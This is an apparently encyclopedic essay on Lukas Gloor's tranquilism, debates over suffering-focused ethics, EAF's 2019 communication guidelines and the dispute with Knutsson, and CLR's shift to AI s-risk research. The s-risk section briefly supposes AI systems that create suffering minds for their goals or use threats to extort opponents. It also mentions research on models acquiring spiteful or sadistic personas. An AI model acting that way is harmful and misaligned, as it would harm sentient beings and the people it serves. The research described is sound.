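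Epicurus's contemporaries found his view of pleasure counterintuitive. The Cyrenaics, a rival school, reportedly scoffed that he thought pleasure was greatest in "the condition of a dead man". Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, defends an Epicurean view on which tranquillity involves much more than the absence of pain. On this view, tranquil people justifiably believe that serious harm is unlikely to befall them, and they reach this state by reasoning and limiting their desires. Gloor's theory does not require any of this. A tranquilist can count contentment from a sleeping pill as a perfect moment, but it would hardly satisfy Voorhoeve's Epicurean, who places a higher value on pleasures that come from using reason and gaining control of one's life.

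### Cravings, preferences and goals

A craving can arise when attention turns to an experience one isn't having, as when a smoker thinks of a cigarette. It can also arise when attention turns to something unwelcome in one's present experience, from a tight shoe to pain so extreme that the sufferer wants it to end no matter what.

A craving exists only while someone feels it, but people have preferences even while unconscious, because preferences are the choices they would make if presented with every option. People may therefore not know whether they have got what they prefer. Gloor also distinguishes cravings, which are involuntary and always take effort to resist, from reflection-based desires, such as wanting a university degree because it serves one's goals.

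On this account, it doesn't matter whether people get what they crave, because distraction can end a craving as well as fulfilment can. Gloor imagines longing for the beach while at work, then falling into an enjoyable conversation with a colleague. The longing disappears, and with it the problem, although the wish never came true. A hedonist will agree that the conversation ended the craving, but may add that the beach would have been better still.

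Pain asymbolia is firmer evidence. People with this unusual condition report feeling pain that doesn't bother them. If there is no reason to relieve such pain for its own sake, then ordinary pain is bad because of the craving to be rid of it, not because of the sensation. Gloor cautions that this depends on the condition really working as described. Even then, it supports only the theory's account of suffering, because someone can hold both that pain is bad only when we mind it and that pleasure is good when we enjoy it.

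### Two hours of pleasure at three in the morning

Gloor's main argument is about what moves us to act. Sometimes we act on reflection, in pursuit of our goals. Otherwise, he claims, we act on cravings, and even the pursuit of pleasure is then an attempt to escape dissatisfaction. Someone who craves alcohol may socialise instead, and someone with a headache may watch Netflix or go to bed early. Another pleasure, or even sleep, can serve just as well, which Gloor takes as evidence that future pleasure doesn't attract us by its own value.

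Gloor illustrates this with a choice. It is three in the morning and you are half-asleep in a warm bed, with nothing bothering you. You learn that you could have the most intense pleasure of your life if you walked through the cold for a minute. The pleasure would last two hours, and after sleeping again you would remember none of it. You might go because experiencing a lot of pleasure is one of your goals, or because imagining the pleasure makes you crave it. But if you have neither the goal nor the craving, he thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed.

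A hedonist can agree that nobody should blame you for staying in bed and still think you would miss something good. The appeal to motivation would also imply that some future pains are not bad for us. Gloor describes cravings as short-sighted, so a future pain will not produce one unless the thought of it troubles us now. Suppose staying in bed would lead to two hours of agony next week, which you would then forget, and this news leaves you completely calm. You have no craving to get up, yet the agony would still be bad for you. A tranquilist has to explain this by what the agony would be like when it came, and a hedonist can equally appeal to what the pleasure would be like.

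### Does happiness motivate us too?

Gloor considers the objection that if suffering is bad because the sufferer needs it to end, happiness may be good because the happy person wants it to continue. He replies that even if all happiness consisted of satisfied cravings, we could still ask whether satisfying a craving is better than never having it. He also denies that all happiness involves a wish for it to continue. Sleeping pills can make people feel content, but people rarely fight off sleep to enjoy the feeling for longer. He suggests that happy states are alike in preventing cravings from forming.

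The sleeping pill example shows only that some happiness lacks this pull. Gloor grants that the pleasures of food and sex may well be satisfied cravings. A single kind of pleasure that is valuable in itself would refute tranquilism. His other reply shows that the theory is consistent but gives a hedonist no reason to adopt it.

Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, has since offered an argument that helps both sides of the dispute over tranquilism. Broi assumes that pleasure reduces to a physical or functional state of the organism. That state by its nature motivates us to prolong the pleasure, as when a warm bath makes us linger. If nothing else about pleasure explains its value, the value depends on our wanting the pleasure and is not intrinsic to it. This threatens hedonists who say that pleasure's goodness is part of the feeling itself, although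 Broi notes that they can escape by denying that feelings reduce to physical or functional states. But the argument doesn't show that pleasure has no value, and Broi means it to cover displeasure too, so it treats happiness and suffering alike, just as the objection to tranquilism does.

Gloor concedes that it is unclear whether tranquilists and hedonists differ in what they observe, in what they predict about the mind, or only in how they interpret the same facts. A hedonist might accept most of his description of cravings and still think that being very happy is much better than being slightly happy. Neuroscience alone cannot settle such a disagreement, because it is partly about what to value.

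Gloor (2020) continued the argument in a forum thread, *Lukas_Gloor's Quick takes*, where he distinguished two meanings of "pleasure is good". He accepted that pleasure is always unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often desire it. But he rejected the claim that more pleasure is always better, because people's psychologies differ and nobody can establish such a claim for everyone by introspection. A reader, EdoArad, objected that the same reasoning would apply to "suffering is bad". *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* also defends symmetry between pleasure and displeasure. It argues that experiences feel better or worse on one continuous scale, and that the case for pleasure being good equally supports displeasure being bad.

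Another reader, MichaelStJules, answered that suffering necessarily matters to the sufferer, at least on some definitions, while a lack of pleasure need not matter to anyone. This is probably the best case for the asymmetry, and it doesn't depend on a theory of motivation. But it compares the presence of suffering with the absence of pleasure, and pleasure that is present also matters to the person enjoying it.

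### Potatoes, newborns and holidays

Tranquilism implies that neither pizza nor potatoes is the better experience if both leave the eater wanting nothing, though most people would rather eat pizza. Gloor answers that this preference comes from comparing the meals from outside. Someone absorbed in eating potatoes isn't thinking about pizza and finds nothing wrong. A tranquilist can say the same about Ord's utopia of muzak and potatoes. Gloor compares the choice of meals to John Stuart Mill's claim that it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Critics of that claim reply that the fool doesn't notice anything lacking.

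This explains how a plain meal can be fine, but not why a more enjoyable one would be no better. The comparison with Mill doesn't help, because Mill's critics can say that the fool's happiness feels as good as a wise person's, whereas pizza and potatoes feel different to the person eating them. Tranquilists also need to make comparisons that the person having the experience isn't making. A migraine is worse than a mild headache, even if the person with the headache isn't comparing the two. Tranquilists can reply that the strength of a craving is part of the experience itself, but so is the strength of a pleasure.

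Contentment seems harder to equate with peak experiences such as holding one's newborn child, winning a world championship or reuniting with the love of one's life after years apart. Gloor replies that much of their appeal comes from what they mean in a person's life, and that the same feelings would lose a substantial part of their appeal if fake memories and trickery produced them. This reply is persuasive but incomplete. It lets him say that achieving one's goals may be valuable in a way that a theory of experience doesn't cover. But the feelings would keep some of their appeal, and to explain that away he has to rely on the reply about pizza.

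Severe depression can leave people with no drive to change anything, which looks like misery without craving. Gloor answers that people can urgently need to feel different while lacking the hope or willpower to act. That is plausible for many depressed people. He adds that if they had no such need, we would not call the feeling bad, but this assumes what the objection questions. A person in numb misery who didn't want anything to be different would be a counterexample, and Gloor doesn't show that no such person exists.

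Finally, someone happily planning a holiday enjoys imagining something she doesn't yet have. Gloor says she isn't craving anything, because she already feels good and has no need to change her present state. This reply works, but in making it he concedes that a person could be driven entirely by anticipation, so not everything that energises us is suffering. He classes anticipation with the pursuit of goals, and admits that people who feel it unusually often may have less sympathy for tranquilism.

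### An empty world

Dreamless sleep, death and non-existence contain no cravings, but tranquilism is defined only for experiences, so it doesn't directly give these states a value. Gloor extends it by reasoning that if something is a problem only when someone experiences it as one, there is no problem in the absence of consciousness. On this view, non-existence is no worse than the best possible experience. Tännsjö pointed out that hedonists also need an extra assumption to equate unconsciousness with a neutral experience.

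Under tranquilism, moments without craving and the absence of experience both have a value of 0, and every moment of craving has a negative value. Creating someone who never craves anything therefore adds nothing, and creating anyone else makes the total worse. In population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, this is a strict form of the procreation asymmetry: creating happy beings has no intrinsic value. It also implies that, on well-being alone, an empty world is better than a world of ten billion blissful people in which one person has a minute of mild craving. The empty world has a value of 0, and the populated one has a value slightly below 0.

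Tranquilism also supports Epicurus's claim that death is nothing to us. The usual objection is that death can harm people by depriving them of good experiences. Gloor replies that if experiences have no positive value, death deprives them of nothing good. But tranquilism goes further than Epicurus did, since it implies, like other views that count only bad experiences, that a painless death would usually be better for a person than living on. On Voorhoeve's Epicurean view, living longer adds nothing only for people who have reached the supremely pleasant, tranquil state, and death may still be bad for those who haven't.

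Gloor intends tranquilism, which evaluates experiences, as only one component of a moral theory, and he does not conclude that anyone should empty the world. People's goals, including the goal of going on living, may also matter in themselves, and people with different values have reason to cooperate. Either consideration can override the judgement that an empty world is better in terms of well-being. Gloor agrees that tranquilism alone gives a counterintuitive answer about killing happy people to prevent a small amount of suffering.

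Gloor thinks the theory is more useful for decisions about whom to create, because goals give less guidance there. It is unclear whether to count the goals a new person would have, and someone could deliberately create a person who prefers endless suffering to non-existence. Some beings can suffer without forming goals. Without a view about experience, he says, we would leave such decisions to the goals of those in power. That is a good reason to have some theory of well-being for beings who don't yet exist, but hedonism could also serve as that theory.

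### Minimalist axiologies and the problem of rescue

In a notice on the essay's webpage, Gloor described it as a draft for a peer-reviewed philosophy journal that he had held back after feedback from Knutsson. The notice was still there in August 2026, and the page listed CLR's website as the place of publication, so the essay probably never appeared in a journal.

Teo Ajantaival, a researcher at the Center for Reducing Suffering, has done the most to develop the idea since. The *Minimalist Axiologies Series* defines minimalist axiologies as views on which there are no independent goods, so one outcome is better than another only because it contains less of what is bad. Tranquilism is one such view, as is Fehige's antifrustrationism, which counts frustrated preferences instead of cravings. The series became a book, *Minimalist Axiologies* (Ajantaival 2024), edited by Vinding.

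One of Ajantaival's answers to the worry about empty worlds is that a world of completely untroubled lives would be just as good as an empty one, and far more people could support it as an ideal. Ajantaival also starts from an empty world, as Vinding did against Ord, and asks whether we would create a nearly perfect world in which one life contained a problem. This argument is open to the same objection as Vinding's, that declining to create people is not the same as killing them.

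Ajantaival also replies that hedonism has disturbing implications of its own. It implies that we should replace an eternal, peaceful paradise with a world of intense bliss that ends in hellish suffering, if there is enough bliss. This is a serious problem for hedonists, but as with Knutsson's reply to the world-destruction argument, it doesn't help the minimalist against someone who rejects both theories.

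According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, critics also argue that minimalist moral views could require absurd acts, such as committing violence or neglecting to save lives. Ajantaival replies that in practice minimalists have strong reasons for nonviolence and cooperation, because violence erodes the norms that prevent terrible outcomes, and that a life can be worth saving for its effects on others.

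The second reason doesn't apply to someone whom nobody needs. If a happy hermit has fallen unconscious in a lake and will drown painlessly, a view that counts only bad experiences gives no reason to rescue the hermit for the hermit's own sake. Vinding's *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing* avoids this, as in the reply to Ord, by counting things other than bad experiences as bad for someone. Gloor can also appeal to the hermit's goal of staying alive. For a happy rabbit with no goals about its future, however, only a theory that counts early death itself as bad gives a reason to rescue it for its own sake.

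### Gloor's later views

In 2017 Gloor was already a moral anti-realist: he didn't think there was one objectively correct morality for everyone. In *Population Ethics Without Axiology*, Gloor (2022) worked out what this implies for creating new beings. He now argued that nothing has intrinsic value, and that things are valuable when they serve someone's interests or goals. The idea came partly from the philosopher Johann Frick, who compares having children to making promises. Keeping a promise you have made is good, but that doesn't give you a reason to make more promises.

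The framework distinguishes minimal morality, which Gloor summarises as "don't be a jerk", from ambitious morality, which is for people who want to do the most altruistic thing. Minimal morality protects the goals of existing people, whatever theory of value an altruist holds. Gloor calls it "preposterous" to think that care for people could justify killing them against their will to spare them future suffering. It would also be wrong to destroy an existing paradise because it contains one pinprick, and respect for existing people arguably even requires creating a new paradise that contains a pinprick.

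Ambitious morality leaves more room for choice. One possible person might ask for the best chance of a happy existence and accept some risk of a bad one, while another might not mind never existing and ask only to avoid a bad life. Gloor thinks altruists can defensibly prioritize either request, or focus on people who already exist or certainly will. Tranquilism fits well with prioritizing the request to avoid a bad life, but in this framework someone who wants to create as many happy beings as possible isn't making a mistake. When a commenter pointed out that people can still have a personal axiology, Gloor agreed and said "without an objective axiology" would have been a more accurate title.

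This protects people from having a theory such as tranquilism imposed on them, but only if others accept minimal morality. In a more recent forum comment, Gloor wrote that if he had solved anything, it was "metaethics and not morality". He thinks many people will be moved by the observation that thwarting others' life goals outside political and social norms is disrespectful and uncooperative. He accepts that there may be no moral argument that would persuade the rest, and hopes everyone else will band together to keep them from gaining too much influence.

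## 2016 to 2026: from moral argument to research on AI risks

Gloor's essays on value explain why suffering might deserve priority, but someone who agrees with them still has to decide what to work on. In September 2016, a month after "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics", FRI published *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, in which David Althaus and Gloor argued that people who accept the earlier essay's reasoning should prioritize preventing s-risks over preventing human extinction.

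### From a moral priority to s-risks

Most effective altruists who cared about the long-term future spoke of existential risks, which Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as risks of events that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition lumps extinction together with outcomes that could be far worse. It also leaves out some disasters. If an event created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already held 10³⁵ happy ones, only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy. Humanity's potential would be nearly intact, but the suffering would still be astronomical.

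They compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets lead to utopias, others combine great happiness with serious suffering, and the worst lead to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Suppose someone expects the future to hold *H* units of happiness and *S* units of suffering, and thinks *r* units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering. For them, preventing extinction is good only if *H*/*S* is greater than *r*. Someone who expects a ratio of 100 to 1 should favor preventing extinction if *r* is 10 but not if *r* is 1,000. On a lexical threshold view, no ratio is high enough if the future will contain suffering beyond the threshold.

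The argument doesn't require much pessimism about the facts. Althaus and Gloor accept that the future will probably contain more happiness than suffering, perhaps much more, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. They reject only the most optimistic estimates, such as the ratio of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on *r*, which is a moral judgement. They also admit that such ratios are meaningless without a specified exchange rate, which is the problem Knutsson had raised about weak negative views.

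Their conclusion requires more than a concern for suffering, however. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists two further premises: longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to our effects on the far future, and a focus on worst cases. Someone who accepts only the moral premise might work on pain relief or factory farming instead. People close to the Center on Long-Term Risk have also questioned longtermism. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), by Sylvester Kollin, Jesse Clifton and two co-authors, appears on the center's *Research* page. It develops the idea that altruists should set aside consequences they have no clue about, and argues that this favours helping in the near term.

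Althaus and Gloor expected the worst cases to come mainly from AI combined with space colonisation. An AI indifferent to suffering might build workers or run simulations that suffer, if this served its goals even slightly. An agent in a conflict might threaten to cause suffering to extort a more compassionate opponent. Each scenario is speculative, but only one has to happen. With ten independent scenarios at 2% each, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. The real scenarios are unlikely to be independent, since many depend on the same kind of AI gaining power, so this reasoning supports the estimate less than it seems to. The same processes could also create happy minds by accident. Part of the reply is that anyone who gives suffering extra weight will still expect the harm to predominate, so this conclusion also depends on one's ethical view.

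### How many people share the goal?

FRI also tried to persuade people who did not share its ethics. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argued that preventing s-risks is "the common interest of many different value systems". They distinguished three kinds of bad outcome:

- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
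- In a net suffering outcome, lives filled mostly with suffering outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the unhappy lives outnumber the happy ones among everyone who will ever live.

A classical utilitarian would like to avoid all three, but might accept either of the first two if doing so created even more happiness. According to theories of rights, s-risks are wrong because extreme suffering violates rights or destroys autonomy. Prioritarians would want to help the worst-off minds first. Sotala and Gloor also give three of the four intuitions from the 2016 essay, all except diminishing returns, as reasons someone might give s-risks special weight.

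This establishes agreement about the goal but not about its importance. Nearly everyone would prevent astronomical suffering if they had to sacrifice nothing else, but a classical utilitarian who expects a very happy future may think the next dollar should go to preventing extinction. Sotala and Gloor recognise the conflict and recommend looking for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. Some work on making superintelligent AI safe might do this, because such an AI could prevent suffering as well as cause it.

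Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, was more explicit about where the priorities diverge. Gloor calls a value system downside-focused if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. Tranquilism, antifrustrationism and many weak negative views fit this definition. In one example, 10% of possible futures continue as today, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10% involve space colonisation that produces suffering on a cosmic scale. Suppose, using invented figures, that each Earth-bound future contains 1 unit of suffering and each space colonisation future contains 1,000,000. Turning every Earth-bound future into a paradise would then prevent 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 units of expected suffering. Cutting the probability of the space colonisation futures by one percentage point would prevent 0.01 × 1,000,000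 = 10,000 units.

Gloor concluded that, apart from work on AI, preventing extinction is an unpromising goal for downside-focused altruists and possibly harmful, since survival makes space colonisation more likely. He thought work on aligning AI with human values was probably good, though an AI that almost shared our values might cause more suffering than one with random goals. He also argued that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks, because they have reason to cooperate with people who hold other values and to be uncertain about their own.

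### Less moral advocacy, more research

Gloor's conclusion was delicate because many effective altruists regarded preventing extinction as a leading priority. In its December 2019 review, the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote that people working on existential risks and people working on s-risks had collaborated little until 2018. EAF had repeatedly asked other effective altruists for feedback. In response, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered "more pressing anyway", and it encouraged others with similar priorities to do the same.

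EAF did not say how much each of these two reasons contributed. The first means that the views of people outside the organisation influenced how prominently it argued for its own. The second is consistent with the ethical essays, because someone convinced by them could still think that research would prevent more suffering than further essays.

### Two sets of guidelines and a grant

EAF wrote the first version of its communication guidelines in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, warned against a combination of three beliefs, which they abbreviated to NNT:

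- Negative future: on its current course, civilisation will probably produce more disvalue than value.
- Naive consequentialist unilateralism: one should always maximise expected value by one's own lights, even against common-sense rules and the views of most other people.
- Taking ideas seriously: one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and pursue them in unconventional ways.

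Someone who held all three beliefs might try to cause human extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. Vollmer and colleagues knew of no such acts, but thought an attempt would probably fail or backfire and so increase suffering. They already discouraged the second belief and considered the third a core idea of effective altruism, so they proposed to advocate the first less.

The guidelines recommended writing about ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". Authors who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions should "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best opposing arguments and, where appropriate, noting how widely effective altruists accept them. The guidelines covered blogs, talks, books and scholarly publications. They also told authors not to lie or distort their views, and to put honesty before cooperation if the two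 conflicted.

Nick Beckstead, a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, a major funder of effective altruist work, wrote matching guidelines for people focused on existential risk. *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain tragedy and suffering, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that creating many flourishing generations has great value. Like EAF, Beckstead asked authors to put the truth first when it conflicted with cooperation.

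Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. So did Bostrom, Ord, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Carl Shulman. Beckstead's reading list included both essays on s-risks and Gloor's essay on downside-focused values, but not "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics" or "Tranquilism".

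In July 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research, general operations and grantmaking. The grant page named Beckstead as one of two investigators. Spread evenly, the grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

### Knutsson's charge of suppression

On 18 July 2019, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent both documents to Knutsson, who had worked for FRI and was a doctoral student at Stockholm University. Torges called them a "coordinated effort" and acknowledged that EAF would promote "future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent". In return, he expected EAF's perspective to be taken more seriously in widely read texts on the long-term future. EAF had already given input on material by 80,000 Hours and a forthcoming book by Ord.

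Knutsson objected and asked FRI to remove him from its website. In an essay that October, Knutsson (2019) charged that the guidelines and the money served to suppress pessimistic views about ethics and value. He reported that EAF had told him, in essence, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines. Torges had also asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper on the world-destruction argument, which a journal had already accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Jonas Vollmer, EAF's other executive director, told Knutsson that he might have discouraged a forum post about the paper if its author had framed the post in terms of world destruction.

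Knutsson also doubted the stated concern about violence. He argued that classical utilitarianism can justify killing too, and that some of the people behind Beckstead's guidelines had done much to promote such theories. This is a fair criticism of singling out pessimism, but the treatment was less one-sided than Knutsson suggested. Beckstead also warned his readers that naive consequentialism can lead to real harm, and asked them to discuss moral uncertainty and other ideas that discourage extremism.

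The more serious question is whether EAF had to restrain its authors to get the grant. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. When he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had set any such condition, it replied that it had nothing to add to the grant page. Torges declined to answer similar questions, including whether Beckstead had edited EAF's document. A footnote in the September version credits Beckstead with the examples of what counts as unacceptable violence, but it doesn't show that he shaped the passages on pessimism.

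EAF wrote in its own review that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. The documents show that EAF linked cooperation with better access to money and that Beckstead had a role in both the guidelines and the grant. They do not show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. Knutsson raised that possibility as a question and wrote that he did not mean to ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI.

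EAF defended the guidelines as a way to prevent violence and build trust between people with different values. It published both documents in December 2019, and admitted that it should have sought feedback more systematically and published them sooner. Publishing them addressed part of the complaint about secrecy, but readers between March and December could not have known that some authors were following the guidelines. A promise of honesty doesn't fully solve this problem, because an author can write nothing false and still leave out the view that the future will be bad.

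### Was the bargain lopsided?

A commenter on EAF's review on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned the terms of the exchange. Classical utilitarians already have reason to care about astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning it, but suffering-focused authors were to present arguments against their own moral views and soften their criticisms of the alternatives. The commenter wrote that the arrangement could be an overall loss for someone who wanted to spread suffering-focused views.

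EAF's representative replied that both sets of guidelines asked authors to mention moral uncertainty and the other side's concerns, and that balanced arguments would also persuade more people in effective altruism. The representative added that EAF's recent workshops and drafts had received a lot of engagement, "unlike our previous [suffering-focused ethics] content". The commenter accepted that the exchange might be fair after all, but still saw a difference in how each side treated the other's concerns.

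The texts support the commenter on this last point. Beckstead asked authors to flag assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, which is a real concession on ethics. But he did not ask them to include the best arguments against those assumptions, while EAF did ask its authors to include the best opposing arguments. Whether the bargain was good depends on the aim, since it gave s-risks a larger audience while the moral arguments for prioritizing them received less attention.

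The commenter suggested a division of labour, with EAF working on s-risks and another organisation promoting suffering-focused views. A similar division now exists. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tobias Baumann co-founded, argues openly for suffering-focused ethics, though it also works on s-risks. Its essays include defences of suffering-focused views by Vinding and Ajantaival, and *Making Concern for Suffering Common Knowledge*, which argues for treating others' suffering as urgently as one's own. Knutsson listed the Center as one of his affiliations in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (2025), an article on how to weigh astronomical suffering against extinction and the loss of positive value. The Center has about three full-time staff and says it is trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire researchers in AI or space governance. There is no evidence that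 the dispute over the guidelines led to its founding.

### AI conflict and a new name

By the end of 2019, EAF was working mainly on s-risks from conflict between advanced AI systems. It thought threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Clifton's research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, followed in January 2020. It covers how powerful AI systems might make credible commitments and could bargain without destructive conflict.

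The agenda left out population ethics and metaethics, although EAF still called them very important. EAF also told donors that they did not need to accept suffering-focused ethics to support its work. They could support it because they thought s-risks were fairly likely compared with very good futures, or because the work was neglected and reasonably tractable.

The name CLR replaced both "Foundational Research Institute", which EAF considered too grandiose and confusing for the research it did, and "Effective Altruism Foundation", which people easily confused with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neither problem concerned ethics, so the change of name is poor evidence that the organisation had abandoned its moral views.

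The definition of s-risks changed too. The 2016 essay originally defined them as risks of suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. In a huge population, the suffering of a small fraction could meet that test. The August 2019 revision instead requires suffering that is significant relative to the future suffering we can expect to influence. This directs attention to the worst scenarios, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) described as futures in which a significant fraction of sentient beings are locked into intense misery.

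### CLR in 2025 and 2026

Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research.

CLR has two main research programmes:

- Model personas: how language models acquire bundles of traits such as spitefulness or sadism, and how training can prevent this.
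- Safe Pareto improvements: changes to bargaining strategies that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that CLR decided to focus the first programme on malevolent personas. CLR says it studies them because they are especially worrying from the perspective of s-risks. All fifteen items from 2026 on CLR's research page belong to one of the two programmes.

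The moral commitment has changed much less than the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *About us* page gives "the reduction of involuntary suffering" as its primary ethical focus. It says that extreme suffering "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness", almost the same words Gloor used on FRI's mission page in 2016. The page also keeps his commitments to pluralism and cooperation.

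The influence of the 2016 ethics essay is easiest to document in the two works on s-risks that soon followed, which both drew on it. The same ethics probably still helps explain why CLR studies cruelty and conflict in AI systems, but the organisation's stated values are not evidence that this essay persuaded its current researchers. Someone who gave happiness and suffering equal weight could also want AI systems to be free of malice and to bargain peacefully.

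In 2025, the website menu of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had a heading called "Fundamentals", with "The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics" as its first entry. The 2026 menu has no such heading, and the essay and "Tranquilism" are now two of 140 entries on the research page. The essay remains online as the first part of a three-part series. The second part is the essay on s-risks, and the third is *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* by DiGiovanni, who now leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements.
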